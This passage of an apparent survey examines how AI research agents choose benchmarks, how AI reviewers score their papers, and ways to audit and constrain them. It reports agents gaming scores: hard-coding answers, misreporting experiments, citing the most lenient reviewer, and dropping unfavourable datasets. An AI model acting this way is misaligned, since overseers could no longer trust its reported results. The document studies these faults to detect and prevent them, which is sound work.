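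The way an agent expresses a gain also affects which gains look large. Zou and colleagues divide the improvement by the full range of the metric, so going from 95% to 97% accuracy counts as 0.02 and going from 60% to 70% counts as 0.10. If the agent instead divides by the remaining room for improvement, the first gain counts as 0.40 and the second as 0.25. It is reasonable to describe the first gain as a 40% cut in errors, but an agent that measures gains this way has no reason to avoid nearly saturated tests.

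Some agents may not be trying to improve scores. The AI Scientist-v2 favoured datasets with high reported scores, which left it the least room for improvement.

The headroom objection changes what the argument predicts for agents that seek gains. Hardly any change helps on a saturated benchmark or a very hard one. Gains come most often on benchmarks in between, where many small changes each help a little. Zou and colleagues found that Autoresearch did well on tasks of this sort and stalled on tasks where most changes failed. An agent that keeps only changes that improve its score should drift towards targets with many small improvements to find. These targets include both trivial problems and very important ones.

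### Fixed scores that led somewhere

According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy's Autoresearch agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model and found that it trained 11% faster. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the time to reach the quality of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours before the changes to 1.80 after.

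So the gains did carry over to another model, though a closely related one. Some may transfer less well than others. The commentator adlrocha points out in *Auto-research* that each experiment lasts five minutes, which tunes the result to one particular chip. The biggest gain in one overnight session came from halving the batch size, the amount of data the model processes between updates. Smaller batches allow more updates in five minutes, so that gain could well shrink in longer training. The agent also noticed that one set of weights had no regularisation, a standard protection against overfitting, although skilled people had maintained the code for months. That finding looks more likely to be useful elsewhere.

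The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality in as little time as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The third record introduced Muon, a new optimizer (a rule for updating the model's weights during training). The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two far larger models, later adopted Muon.

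Muon is the best evidence that small gains on a small benchmark can teach something. But the same contest also shows that the size of a gain is a poor guide to its importance. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to techniques that contestants imported from papers or software libraries, 3.0-fold to adaptations and only 1.6-fold to ideas they invented. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31-fold. Muon is one of the inventions, so it made training at most about 1.6 times faster. Moving the code to a newly released attention library gave a 30% gain in a single step, but showed only that the library was fast. An agent that ranked ideas by measured speedup could easily have put the library close to Muon.

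Human researchers invented the Muon optimizer. By April 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a human, and METR rated all four as shallow or moderate in depth. One of those agents did find a bug that people had missed for months, in which the compiled code ignored a setting. METR warns against concluding much from four records, since most recent human records were no deeper. Nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded the successful ones, and tricks that work at this scale may not work on large models.

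Later experiments gave agents much more computing power. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 spent two weeks and about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest in which they could change little besides the optimizer and its settings. Their best recipe reached the target in 2,930 training steps, beating the human record, which was then 2,990. The agents produced it by tuning and combining published methods. When every idea had to pass a novelty check, they couldn't improve on the baseline.

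The agents also abandoned some ideas too early. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate to suit it, so a promising method could score worse than a familiar one with well-tuned settings.

A larger follow-up, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covered 153 runs by 18 models with no internet access. To guard against lucky results, it counted a record only if the average of eight runs on fixed seeds beat the target by a set margin, which a borderline recipe would clear by luck about once in a thousand tries. Fable 5 did best, reducing the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, while the latest human claim was 2,600. The gains met a strict standard, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect doesn't have a strong conviction that methods from such contests work at larger scale.

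The clearest evidence of transfer comes from a system that improves research agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite another's code. Each rewritten agent worked on varied tasks, guided by a public score. The system then graded the agent's solutions on hidden data and kept the rewrite only if this grade beat the previous best. It kept seven of 99 rewrites in eight days.

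The final agent did better than the original on four outside benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. In a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for honesty. However, an earlier version beat the highest-graded agent on two of the four outside benchmarks.

Automated weak-to-strong research, which looks for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, is a less settled case. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes one such system, the Automated Alignment Researcher, as hill-climbing on a single reward, and cites it as an example of work in which the gap between the score and true quality is often large. A high reward there is a reason to test the method on other models and data, but it is not yet a finding about alignment.

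In all of these cases people chose the target, mostly with care. Faster training of language models is valuable even if nobody learns why the speedup works. The successes show that an agent can produce something useful by maximising a well-chosen number.

### Good scores and wrong answers

A score can also be misleading when people chose the target carefully. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench, where agents try many solutions and submit the one with the best validation score. The share of attempts that won a medal would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if the agents had submitted the solution that did best on the hidden test.

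That figure probably overstates the damage. When many solutions are scored on the hidden test, the best one is partly lucky, for the same reason as the best of twenty equal variants, and no honest selection method could find it every time. The figure is therefore an upper limit on what better selection could add. It also does not show that validation scores are useless, since choosing without them would surely be worse.

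*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* looks at first like a textbook case of Goodhart's law. It compared Claude Code and Codex, with three runs each. The agents had to use an error-filled transcript to identify which Quran verses a person had recited. In the initial setup, they could see all the data, and the scoring program printed the right answer whenever they got one wrong. Codex reached an average error score of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code, and each of Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers.

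The memorising stopped after the warning about hidden data, but this can't be attributed to the warning alone. At the same time, the researchers began to hold back part of the data, stopped printing the answers and isolated the runs from one another.

Surprisingly, the agent that had gamed the score harder also had the better general method. On the main part of the task, Codex had an average error of 0.085 on the hidden data, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. Driving its error on the visible data down towards 0.007 neither improved nor worsened Codex's results on the hidden data, which looks like what El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak law. Codex did once mistake ordinary speech for a recitation, a rare error that carried a heavy penalty in the scoring. The best program, one of Codex's, replaced a hand-built pipeline and had about a tenth of the pipeline's error on the hidden data.

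He et al. describe a case in which a good score concealed a wrong theory. In DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of simulated worlds with made-up laws, an agent designs experiments, watches how particles move and submits a law with an explanation. The benchmark tests the law on new trajectories and grades the explanation separately. In 31 old runs by three frontier agents, He et al. found that some agents submitted laws that didn't fit their own data. Another agent's law predicted every new trajectory to within the noise but named the wrong force, because the agent had experimented only under mild conditions, where the right and wrong laws give the same results.

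They then told an agent after each experiment how badly its current law fitted the data and what range of conditions it had covered so far. The agent had to comment on both before it went on. They compared two runs, one with this information and one without, in a world with three hidden kinds of particle. Without it, the agent's law predicted trajectories well enough to pass, but its explanation scored 0.4, short of the 0.75 it needed. With it, the agent worked out that the particles responded differently to the force, its explanation scored 1.0, and its error on the trajectories was 90 times smaller.

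He and colleagues call this single pair of runs an existence proof, not an evaluation. The failure under mild conditions is more relevant to choosing benchmarks. The agent hadn't cheated or overfitted, and its predictions were correct, but it had tested its theory only where the theory was bound to succeed. Testing a new method on an easy benchmark has the same problem.

### What happens after the choice

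Even a strong pull towards easy targets would do little damage if someone reliably caught the bad ones later. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model how well the scores that reviewers give track the true value of papers. Reviewers check a share q of the claims properly. They judge the rest by proxies such as benchmark gains, which add random error. If r is the variance of that error divided by the variance of true value, the correlation between score and value is

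ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r)

Suppose a conference can properly check 250 of its 1,000 papers, so q is 0.25, and that proxy error varies as much as true value, so r is 1. The correlation is then 0.80. If the field saturates, so that papers differ only half as much in true value, r rises to 4 and the correlation falls to 0.55. If agents then double the number of submissions and nobody adds reviewers, the correlation falls to 0.50.

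The formula somewhat overstates the correlation because it gives every paper a blend of checked and unchecked judgement. In the written description by You and colleagues, reviewers check each paper either fully or not at all. In that case, (1 − q) should not be squared, and the correlation falls from 0.55 to 0.50. The model also treats the error as unrelated to true value. If reviewers systematically overrate gains on easy benchmarks, the correlation could be lower still.

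You et al. also model how authors divide their effort between finding the truth and improving appearances. In the model, the less often reviewers check and the easier it is to improve a proxy, the less effort goes into finding the truth, and past a certain point a rational author puts in none. The model is simplified and doesn't measure any actual conference, and researchers care about more than acceptance. But automation plausibly makes checks less frequent and proxies easier to improve, because agents produce claims faster than people can check them and can tune a benchmark score for a few dollars.

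Later correction sometimes works. Other laboratories tried Muon on models thousands of times larger than the one in the contest, and kept it because it still helped. But few results will get such an expensive test. A language model is the first reviewer of many agent-written papers, and it is often part of the system that wrote the paper.

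## Whether self-review rewards visible gains

Research agents use AI reviews for three purposes. During a project, a language model selects which of several finished experiments to build on. Once there is a draft, a model comments on it and the agent revises. At the end, a model gives the paper a score or verdict that readers and developers may rely on.

Selection, comments and certification could each favour a visible gain on a familiar benchmark. A selector that goes by raw scores will tend to abandon the branch with the harder dataset. An agent told in comments to get stronger results has a reason to look for data on which results are stronger. If a certifier gives higher marks to papers that claim "state of the art", papers on benchmarks where a record is within reach will score better, and developers who tune their system to those marks will get more such papers.

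### Selecting experiments

In a controlled experiment on selection, Luo and colleagues had The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory carry out research projects on one dataset of symbol strings, and logged the plan, code and scores of every attempt. From each of 20 projects per system, they took five attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version of each set in which they reversed only the order of the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system's selector chose ten times from each version of every set, making 200 choices per version.

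Test scores shouldn't influence this choice, because the chosen attempt's score would then be partly luck. A selector that ignored test scores would choose the same attempts in both versions. A selector that used only test scores would choose the fifth-ranked attempt in the reversed version as often as it chose the top-ranked one in the original.

| Rank by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist-v2, original | The AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
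|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores changed, so they caused the shift. They affected The AI Scientist-v2 much more than Agent Laboratory. The AI Scientist-v2 chose the worst attempt 49.0% of the time, up from 0% in the original version, while Agent Laboratory still chose the best attempt more often than any other. The systems may differ partly because Agent Laboratory grades each attempt separately, whereas The AI Scientist-v2 compares all five side by side, which probably makes the highest number stand out more.

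This preference for good test results differs from a preference for easy benchmarks. All five attempts used the same dataset, so none could score higher by having an easier test. When attempts use different datasets, a selector might still allow for difficulty, for example by comparing each score with its baseline. Luo and colleagues did not test whether a selector would choose 98% on an easy dataset over 65% on a hard one, a choice The AI Scientist-v2 can face. A selector that lets one good result outweigh two that contradict it would probably choose the 98%, but nobody has checked.

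The reversed attempts were also odd because validation and test scores should nearly agree on clean data. A careful researcher who saw them disagree would look for a bug before choosing anything, but the selectors had no option except to choose.

Selecting methods by test score does more harm when the test set is small. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. On the 10,000 test strings in this experiment, the best of the five scores will be too high by about half a point on average. On a test of 500 questions, it will be about two points too high, which is enough to be mistaken for an improvement.

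### Commenting on drafts

In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents could request reviews from a subagent that saw only the PDF and a conference review form. The subagent never accepted a draft in either project, over many rounds of revision. The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

The final self-review report on the persona paper even criticised the choice of what to measure, calling the five hand-picked traits "the friendliest possible case" and questioning whether a fixed word list could measure verbosity. The human expert made much the same criticisms. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviews did include serious faults like these, but among so many minor ones that the agents did not prioritise them.

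Comments did sometimes lead to new experiments. After scoring 3 out of 10 on its first self-review, the persona agent ran the stronger follow-up tests the reviewer had asked for. But neither agent abandoned its main approach and started again, although both had the time and money to do so.

The agents also had access to three outside reviewing tools. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the other two and the self-review were far more critical. Both agents gave the lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An agent with several reviewers can choose the most favourable one, much as it can choose a favourable benchmark.

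The steady rejections don't prove that the self-review was accurate. The human experts rejected both papers too, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The self-review was also milder, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers the experts scored 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents in ResearchArena reviewed their own ideas, experiments and drafts, and revised up to three times if a score fell below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues found that revising the experiments raised the self-review score by about two points per round for all three agents. Kimi Code's score rose in 91% of these rounds, yet its papers misreported their experiments most often, which suggests that an agent can satisfy its own review without running sound experiments.

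### Certifying the finished paper

The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer runs on OpenAI's o4-mini in the 2026 version. It writes five separate reviews of a paper under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The model then acts as the conference's area chair, combining the five reviews and deciding whether to accept the paper. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with the real ones at ICLR, another leading conference. They took their human baseline from a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees independently judged the same papers.

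Balanced accuracy in the table below is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Share of rejected papers it accepts | Share of accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

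The 2025 papers are the better test because the model can't have seen those decisions in training. On these papers, the Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy equals the human figure, but it errs toward acceptance, accepting about half of the papers it should reject. The human committee erred mostly by rejecting papers that the other committee accepted. The comparison is rough because the two conferences had different papers.

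Leniency is a bigger problem for agent-written papers, because so few of them are good. Suppose 100 papers out of 1,000 deserve acceptance. At the 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept 83 of those and 468 of the other 900, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would deserve acceptance. At human reviewers' error rates, the share would still be only 24%.

Lu and colleagues also use the Automated Reviewer to compare versions of their system. It gives higher scores to papers produced with newer models and with more computing per paper. If its scores favor visible gains, this measure of progress has the same bias.

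The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which sees only the manuscript, separates good papers from bad ones poorly. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 200 human-written papers from ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. It gave the accepted papers 5.59 out of 10 on average and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. The conference's human reviewers gave them 6.54 and 5.02, a gap of 1.52. This comparison favors the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers got in. But a gap of 0.25 is small even without the comparison, because the scores vary so widely that a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

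Zhang and colleagues also had the three agents review all 117 agent-written papers with read-only access to the code and logs, so these reviewers could catch invented numbers. Their average scores were lower than the manuscript-only reviewer's by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 for Codex's and 0.86 for Kimi Code's. They didn't score the 200 human papers, so there is no gap between human and agent papers to compare with the gaps of 0.25 and 1.52.

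Scores depend heavily on which model does the reviewing. Codex gave the 117 papers an average of 2.9, Claude Code 3.9 and Kimi Code 5.7. Zhang and colleagues consider these differences in severity more important than any favouritism towards a reviewer's own papers. There may still be a little favouritism, since after allowing for each reviewer's severity and each author's average, Codex scored its own papers about 0.6 points higher than expected, Claude Code 0.3 and Kimi Code 0.2.

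Other studies find AI reviewers generous. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), language models gave at least a 3 to papers that human reviewers rated 2.5 or lower, and inflated scores less for papers that humans rated highly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of ICLR papers. They appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model and 16 of 50 by a GPT model, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

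It's less clear whether AI reviewers prefer AI-written papers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), they accepted 78% of papers written by language models and 49% of those written by people. In ResearchArena, the Stanford tool recommended accepting 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected, compared with 41% of Claude Code's papers and smaller shares of the other agents' papers.

Two AI reviewers with the same bias toward impressive results would agree with each other, so agreement doesn't show that their scores are right. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had three models score 75 papers from five research agents. Gemini's and Claude's rankings correlated at 0.907, but GPT-5.4's correlated with either at only about 0.32. Gemini and Claude both scored the 15 papers from FARS more than twice as high as those from any other agent, and this difference alone may account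 for much of their agreement.

A reviewer that sees only the final output may also miss what an agent left out. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) planted one fault in each of eight packages of study files and showed them to 18 AI judges. When the fault was a visible contradiction, such as unequal computing budgets for methods under comparison, 16 to 18 judges flagged it. When a required results file was missing, only one did. Many of the others abstained, as their instructions allowed, and none declared a faulty package clean. Eight constructed cases are a small sample, but a dataset that an agent tried and then dropped without reporting it would be a similar gap.

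Conference review is no longer a fully independent check on AI reviewers, because many conference reviewers now use AI themselves. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a randomised experiment at the conference ICML, a text detector classed 52% of reviews as human-written for papers under the stricter policy on AI use, and 37% for papers under the more permissive one. Such detectors make mistakes, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

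### How negative results score

Papers that report failures don't seem to score badly with AI reviewers, which suggests that these reviewers don't simply reward gains. Zhang and colleagues observed that both kinds of AI reviewer gave credit for honesty about negative results. The researchers think human reviewers would not count this as a strength.

The individual paper scores fit this. Claude Code wrote three papers with a negative result in the title, and the manuscript-only reviewer gave them an average of 5.97, against 5.45 for all of Claude Code's papers. Codex's five such papers averaged 4.94, against 4.93 overall. Kimi Code's only such paper got 4.40, against 4.24 overall. Nine papers are too few to show that negative results raise scores, but there is no sign of a penalty.

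The reviewers that could see the code may have given this credit because of their guidelines. They were warned not to demand SOTA results from papers that don't claim any, and told that an honest negative result can be significant. The manuscript-only reviewer is a separate tool, so those guidelines can't explain its scores.

Kimi Code's results also count against the idea that claimed gains raise scores. Most of its papers proposed a new method, yet it got the lowest scores of the three agents. Its papers were also the shortest and had the fewest figures, which may have lowered its scores more than the claimed gains raised them.

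The manuscript-only reviewer gave Codex's 12-item pilot on Stack Overflow answers a 6.30, one of Codex's best scores and well above the average for accepted human papers. The reviewer seems to have rewarded modest framing without accounting for how much such a small test could show. This supports the earlier worry that an agent can score well with a weak test if the write-up is honest.

Human reviewers will accept a negative result too, at least when they have asked for one. Lu and colleagues hand-picked three of The AI Scientist's most promising papers and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR 2025. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored 6.33 on average, enough for acceptance. The workshop was about the limits of deep learning, including ideas that hadn't worked, and it accepted 70% of submissions.

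Working in a familiar field may raise a paper's score from a reviewer that sees only the manuscript. That reviewer gave Codex's papers 5.16 on topics that need a graphics card, such as computer vision, and 4.55 on the others. Kimi Code's papers got 4.32 and 4.12. The reviewers with access to the code scored Codex's papers about equally on both kinds of topic and gave Kimi Code's papers lower scores on the graphics-card topics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a good-looking paper is easier to write in an established field with familiar baselines. But Claude Code's scores from the manuscript-only reviewer were nearly the same on both kinds of topic, and the two groups of topics differ in much more than their benchmarks.

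### A direct test

Several papers suggest that AI reviewers prefer positive results. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, lists this preference among the biases that models inherit from their training data. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that models trained on a literature with few failures may be bad at recognising flawed work, and proposes giving them failed studies to read before they review. These are reasonable suspicions, but not measurements. According to *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), Vasu and colleagues measured a different bias in 2026, finding that AI reviewers favour confident writing over substance. That bias would help any paper that makes a bold claim, whether the claim is a SOTA result or a negative one.

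No known experiment varies a SOTA claim, or the familiarity of a dataset, while keeping the rest of the paper the same. The closest is *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), which compares reviews of real papers with reviews of versions edited to claim too much. In one example, the original paper said that a speech model beat text-only baselines and earlier speech models, and the edited version said that it "outperforms all existing models". A good reviewer would give the edited version a lower score, but the automatic reviewers in the study failed to detect such faults. So an unsupported SOTA claim may well go unpenalized, though this finding doesn't show whether it raises a paper's score.

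*Prestige over merit* (2025) has a language model score the same manuscript repeatedly, with only the author's name and institution changed. A similar experiment could test whether a SOTA claim raises a paper's review score. It could use two versions of a paper whose method scores 85.0%, with a variation of 0.3 points between runs. One version would give the best earlier score as 84.9%, which makes the new method a record, and the other would give it as 85.1%. Both differences are within the noise, so readers learn the same thing from either version, and the two should get the same review score. A five-point lead would make a poor test, because a real lead of that size is a good reason to score a paper higher.

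The effect of a benchmark's familiarity is harder to isolate. If the experimenter replaced CIFAR-10 with an unknown name, a reviewer could fairly object that there were no comparable results from other work. It would be better to use an invented dataset in both versions, with the same baselines, and change only a sentence about how many earlier papers have used it.

Each AI reviewer would score every version several times in separate sessions. If the score difference between two versions of a paper typically varies by about one point on a ten-point scale, 125 papers would give an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of a quarter of a point. Human reviewers should score some of the same papers, since AI reviewers may have learned the bias from humans.

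Selectors need a separate test, where the same method has the same lead over its baseline on an easy dataset and a hard one, and the selector chooses which experiment to continue. The last step would be to return the biased and unbiased scores to agents that choose their own benchmarks and see whether their next choices differ. They might not, since the agents in the shadow evaluations received plenty of criticism of their data and mostly responded by changing the wording.

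## How to detect and prevent poor benchmark choice

In the shadow evaluations, criticism of a finished draft did little to change the data behind it. Objections are more useful before the experiments start, but whoever raises them needs some idea of what makes a benchmark a sound choice.

### When a familiar benchmark is the right one

A familiar benchmark makes sense for comparing a new method with older ones that already have scores on it. Running a dozen older methods on a new dataset takes a lot of time and compute, and an agent that has to rebuild them may build them badly.

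Familiar benchmarks are also good for checking that a code change hasn't broken anything. Someone who has rewritten a training program to run faster can train a small network on CIFAR-10 and see whether it still reaches the usual accuracy. The benchmark doesn't need headroom for this check, because the accuracy is only supposed to stay the same.

Even a nearly saturated benchmark can reveal specific failures. On the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a set of 41 engineering tasks, the agent Codex gave workable answers to 40 of the 41 public tasks and to all 41 tasks in a held-out version. The benchmark can't rank the best agents, but every agent made the same mistake on one storage-scheduling task, which the overall scores alone would not have shown.

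Small tests are also useful as pilots. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, asked language models to predict which of two machine learning programs would get the better test score. Models that only read the plans and code were right about 65% to 67% of the time. An agent that could first run cut-down versions of the programs was right 78.5% of the time with five minutes for its pilots, and 84.0% with four hours. Pilots on the full data were more reliable than pilots on a sample, and pilots that removed a program's learning-rate schedule were much less reliable. These figures exclude pairs of programs that nearly tied, so they aren't evidence that a pilot can detect a small improvement.

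### Questions to ask before the experiments

Someone who reviews an agent's plan can ask four questions about its benchmark:

- What would we learn if the method won, and what would we learn if it lost?
- Is the expected gain larger than the noise?
- Is the baseline the best current method, and will the agent tune it as carefully as its own?
- Why did the agent leave out harder datasets?

The FrozenLake experiment fails on the first question, because its baseline left the new method nothing to improve.

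The second question has a numerical answer. Suppose a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation σ, and the agent expects a gain of δ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual significance level, it needs about

n ≈ 15.7 (σ/δ)²

runs of each method. With σ at 0.3 points, as for some networks on CIFAR-10, a gain of half a point takes six or seven runs of each method. A gain of a tenth of a point takes about 140. An agent that plans one run of each has chosen a test that can't answer its question.

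A reviewer can check the baseline by searching for recent methods and finding out whether their code runs. An agent can have good reasons to leave out harder datasets, such as faulty labels or a cost beyond its budget, so the reviewer should check the logs to see whether the agent looked at the harder data.

### Auditing the logs

Luo and colleagues built an automatic auditor that checks for poor benchmark choice and three other faults. For each fault, they collected 200 projects from The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, half with the fault and half without, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to give a yes-or-no verdict on each project. They gave the model only the paper and the task description in one condition, and added the logs and code in the other.

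| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

For benchmark choice, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 72.5%. Luo and colleagues report that the improvement was significant at p < 10⁻⁷ for every fault, but the published accuracies for benchmark choice imply a larger p-value of about 0.002. The improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance.

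The false alarms matter more when the fault is less common than in this test. Suppose 100 papers out of 1,000 have a poorly chosen benchmark. The auditor would flag 87 of those and 378 of the other 900, so only about 19% of its flags would be right. But only 13 of the 535 papers it didn't flag would have the fault. A human reviewer could skip about half of the papers and still see 87 of the 100 faulty ones, but a flag alone isn't enough reason to reject a paper.

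The auditor's instructions probably cause some of the false alarms. They tell the auditor to check whether the agent chose the easiest benchmarks on the list, ignored harder or more standard ones without justification, got suspiciously high scores, or chose data that didn't fit the research question. They don't tell the auditor to consider what the result is for. Using CIFAR-10 to check that nothing broke can be sensible, but it could fail the first three tests. The auditor also had a list of all the available benchmarks. An ordinary project has no such list, so someone would first have to compile the plausible alternatives.

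A newer model would probably do better, although reading long logs is still hard. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave current models 169 logs of research agents at work and asked them to find the commands that gamed the score. The cheating was real in 41 logs, and the researchers had planted it in the other 128. The median log had more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was a hack. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that accounts for both missed hacks and false accusations. A benchmark choice should be easier to find, since the agent usually states it in the plan. The auditor must still judge whether the choice was reasonable, and a longer log may not help with that.

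Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated paper. Review results from ResearchArena support this. An AI reviewer given only the manuscripts rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as the average human submission to ICLR 2025. After reviewers also examined the code and logs, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers by Claude Code and two other agents would meet the standard of a top conference.

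### Hiding the scores

The AI Scientist-v2 stopped favouring easy datasets when the experimenters removed the SOTA scores from its prompt, so hiding the scores may help prevent poor benchmark choice. But an agent that can't see the scores can't tell whether a benchmark is saturated, how large an improvement is possible or whether its baseline is out of date.

A separate program could hold existing methods' scores on each dataset and tell the agent only whether there is room for the gain the agent expects. Once the agent has recorded its choice, the program could release the exact scores so the agent can pick a proper baseline. No one seems to have tested this. It would work best for new or obscure datasets, since a language model will have learned in training that methods score above 99% on MNIST, and a literature search would reveal most other scores.

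Changing the prompt may be easier. Luo and colleagues' prompt asked for benchmarks that fit an algorithm's strengths. Asking instead for benchmarks that could expose its weaknesses would not require hiding any information. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions. The kind of research it did changed with the one or two sentences that set its area and with the procedure it followed to form a question. This evidence comes from development runs without a controlled comparison, but it suggests that small changes in wording can influence what an agent studies.

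### Protecting the result

He et al. argue that a research agent shouldn't use the same score to guide its search and to prove its result. They borrow the idea from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs. A fuzzer chooses what to try next using code coverage, a record of which parts of the program have run, but it reports a bug only when a separate check detects one. A research agent could likewise guide its search with an easily computed signal of progress, but claim a result only when evidence that the search never used supports it.

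*AIRA_2* (2026) implements this separation. An outside program scores every candidate on hidden data, so the agent can't misreport its results. The agent sees only the score. A second hidden dataset, which the search never uses, determines the final choice, and a third provides the test score.

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) instead gives agents more feedback and changes the final test. The agents choose training data to improve a language model and see its full answers on one set of benchmarks. The reported score comes from a second set, which covers the same abilities with different questions. If the model improves only on the first set, the agent has fitted it to those benchmarks without making it more capable.

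Hidden test data also needs to be checked for overlap with the data the agent has worked with. In one astronomy task in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), 26.7% of the test galaxies appeared in both sets because the original sources overlapped. Leaving those galaxies out didn't meaningfully change the results.

Protected validation doesn't improve the choice of benchmark. If an agent chooses MNIST and validates its method on hidden digits, its score will be accurate, but only for MNIST. He et al. say that their approach begins once someone has declared the research problem, and doesn't cover changes to the problem itself. A hidden second benchmark does prevent the agent from picking an easy final test, but people then have to choose that test well.

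### Fixing the study in advance

Waks and Glocker propose a "study contract" that a person approves before an agent runs anything. It states the research question, how broad a claim the study may support, the data, the methods to compare, the metrics and the decision rules. It also lists every planned run, the evidence each claim needs and the changes the agent may make during the study. The agent can propose amendments to the contract but can't approve them.

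The list of runs makes selective reporting easier to catch. If the contract lists 24 runs and only 20 succeed, the record must account for all 24. An agent that planned to use four datasets couldn't quietly drop the one where its method did badly.

In a small test, a program that compared each study with its contract caught all eight planted faults and passed all eight clean versions. This shows little about how well contracts would work in general, because the program had a rule written for each fault. Parts of the design, including general enforcement of the rules for changes during a study, haven't been built yet.

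*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low cost makes fixing plans in advance more necessary, because expense no longer discourages researchers from trying analyses until one works. The paper is responding to the objection that such plans make little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. A plan can specify metrics and decision thresholds as well as hypotheses, and agents can still explore as long as they label those results as exploratory.

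A contract fixes the target even when the target is bad. Waks and Glocker warn that an agent scored on how many of its claims pass could propose narrow studies that are trivial to satisfy. Only the approval step can improve the target, and only if the approver asks why this benchmark is worth using. That takes time, and FARS finished a paper about every two and a half hours during its first public run. A person could approve broad research programmes and inspect a random sample of individual plans, but would then miss some poor choices.

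### Agents that build their own tests

If no existing benchmark suits the question, an agent could build one. Li and colleagues tested this with AutoBenchmark, in which Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 designs benchmarks for research agents. The model decides what to measure, gathers sources and writes ten tasks with grading criteria and reference solutions. Muse Spark and a weaker model then attempt the tasks. The designing agent reads their answers and revises the benchmark over ten rounds, aiming for lower scores.

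The easiest way for an agent to lower scores on the tasks it writes is to make them impossible. A broken grader or a missing file would lower scores as effectively as a hard problem. AutoBenchmark therefore runs the agent's reference solution first and sends the tasks back unless that solution scores at least 0.9 out of 1. This check isn't enough by itself, because the agent knows the answers when it writes the solution, so a task to guess a secret number would pass.

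An AI judge then checks whether the benchmark measures what it should and is correct, feasible and useful, and gives an overall verdict. Only versions that pass all five checks can become the basis for the next round. In one run, the version with the lowest score so far failed the feasibility check, so the agent had to go back to an earlier one. Models outside the loop also attempt the tasks. Their results, which the agent never sees, help show whether the tasks are hard in general or only for the models the agent was trying to defeat. The judge and the agent are both Muse Spark, so the judge may miss the same problems the agent does.

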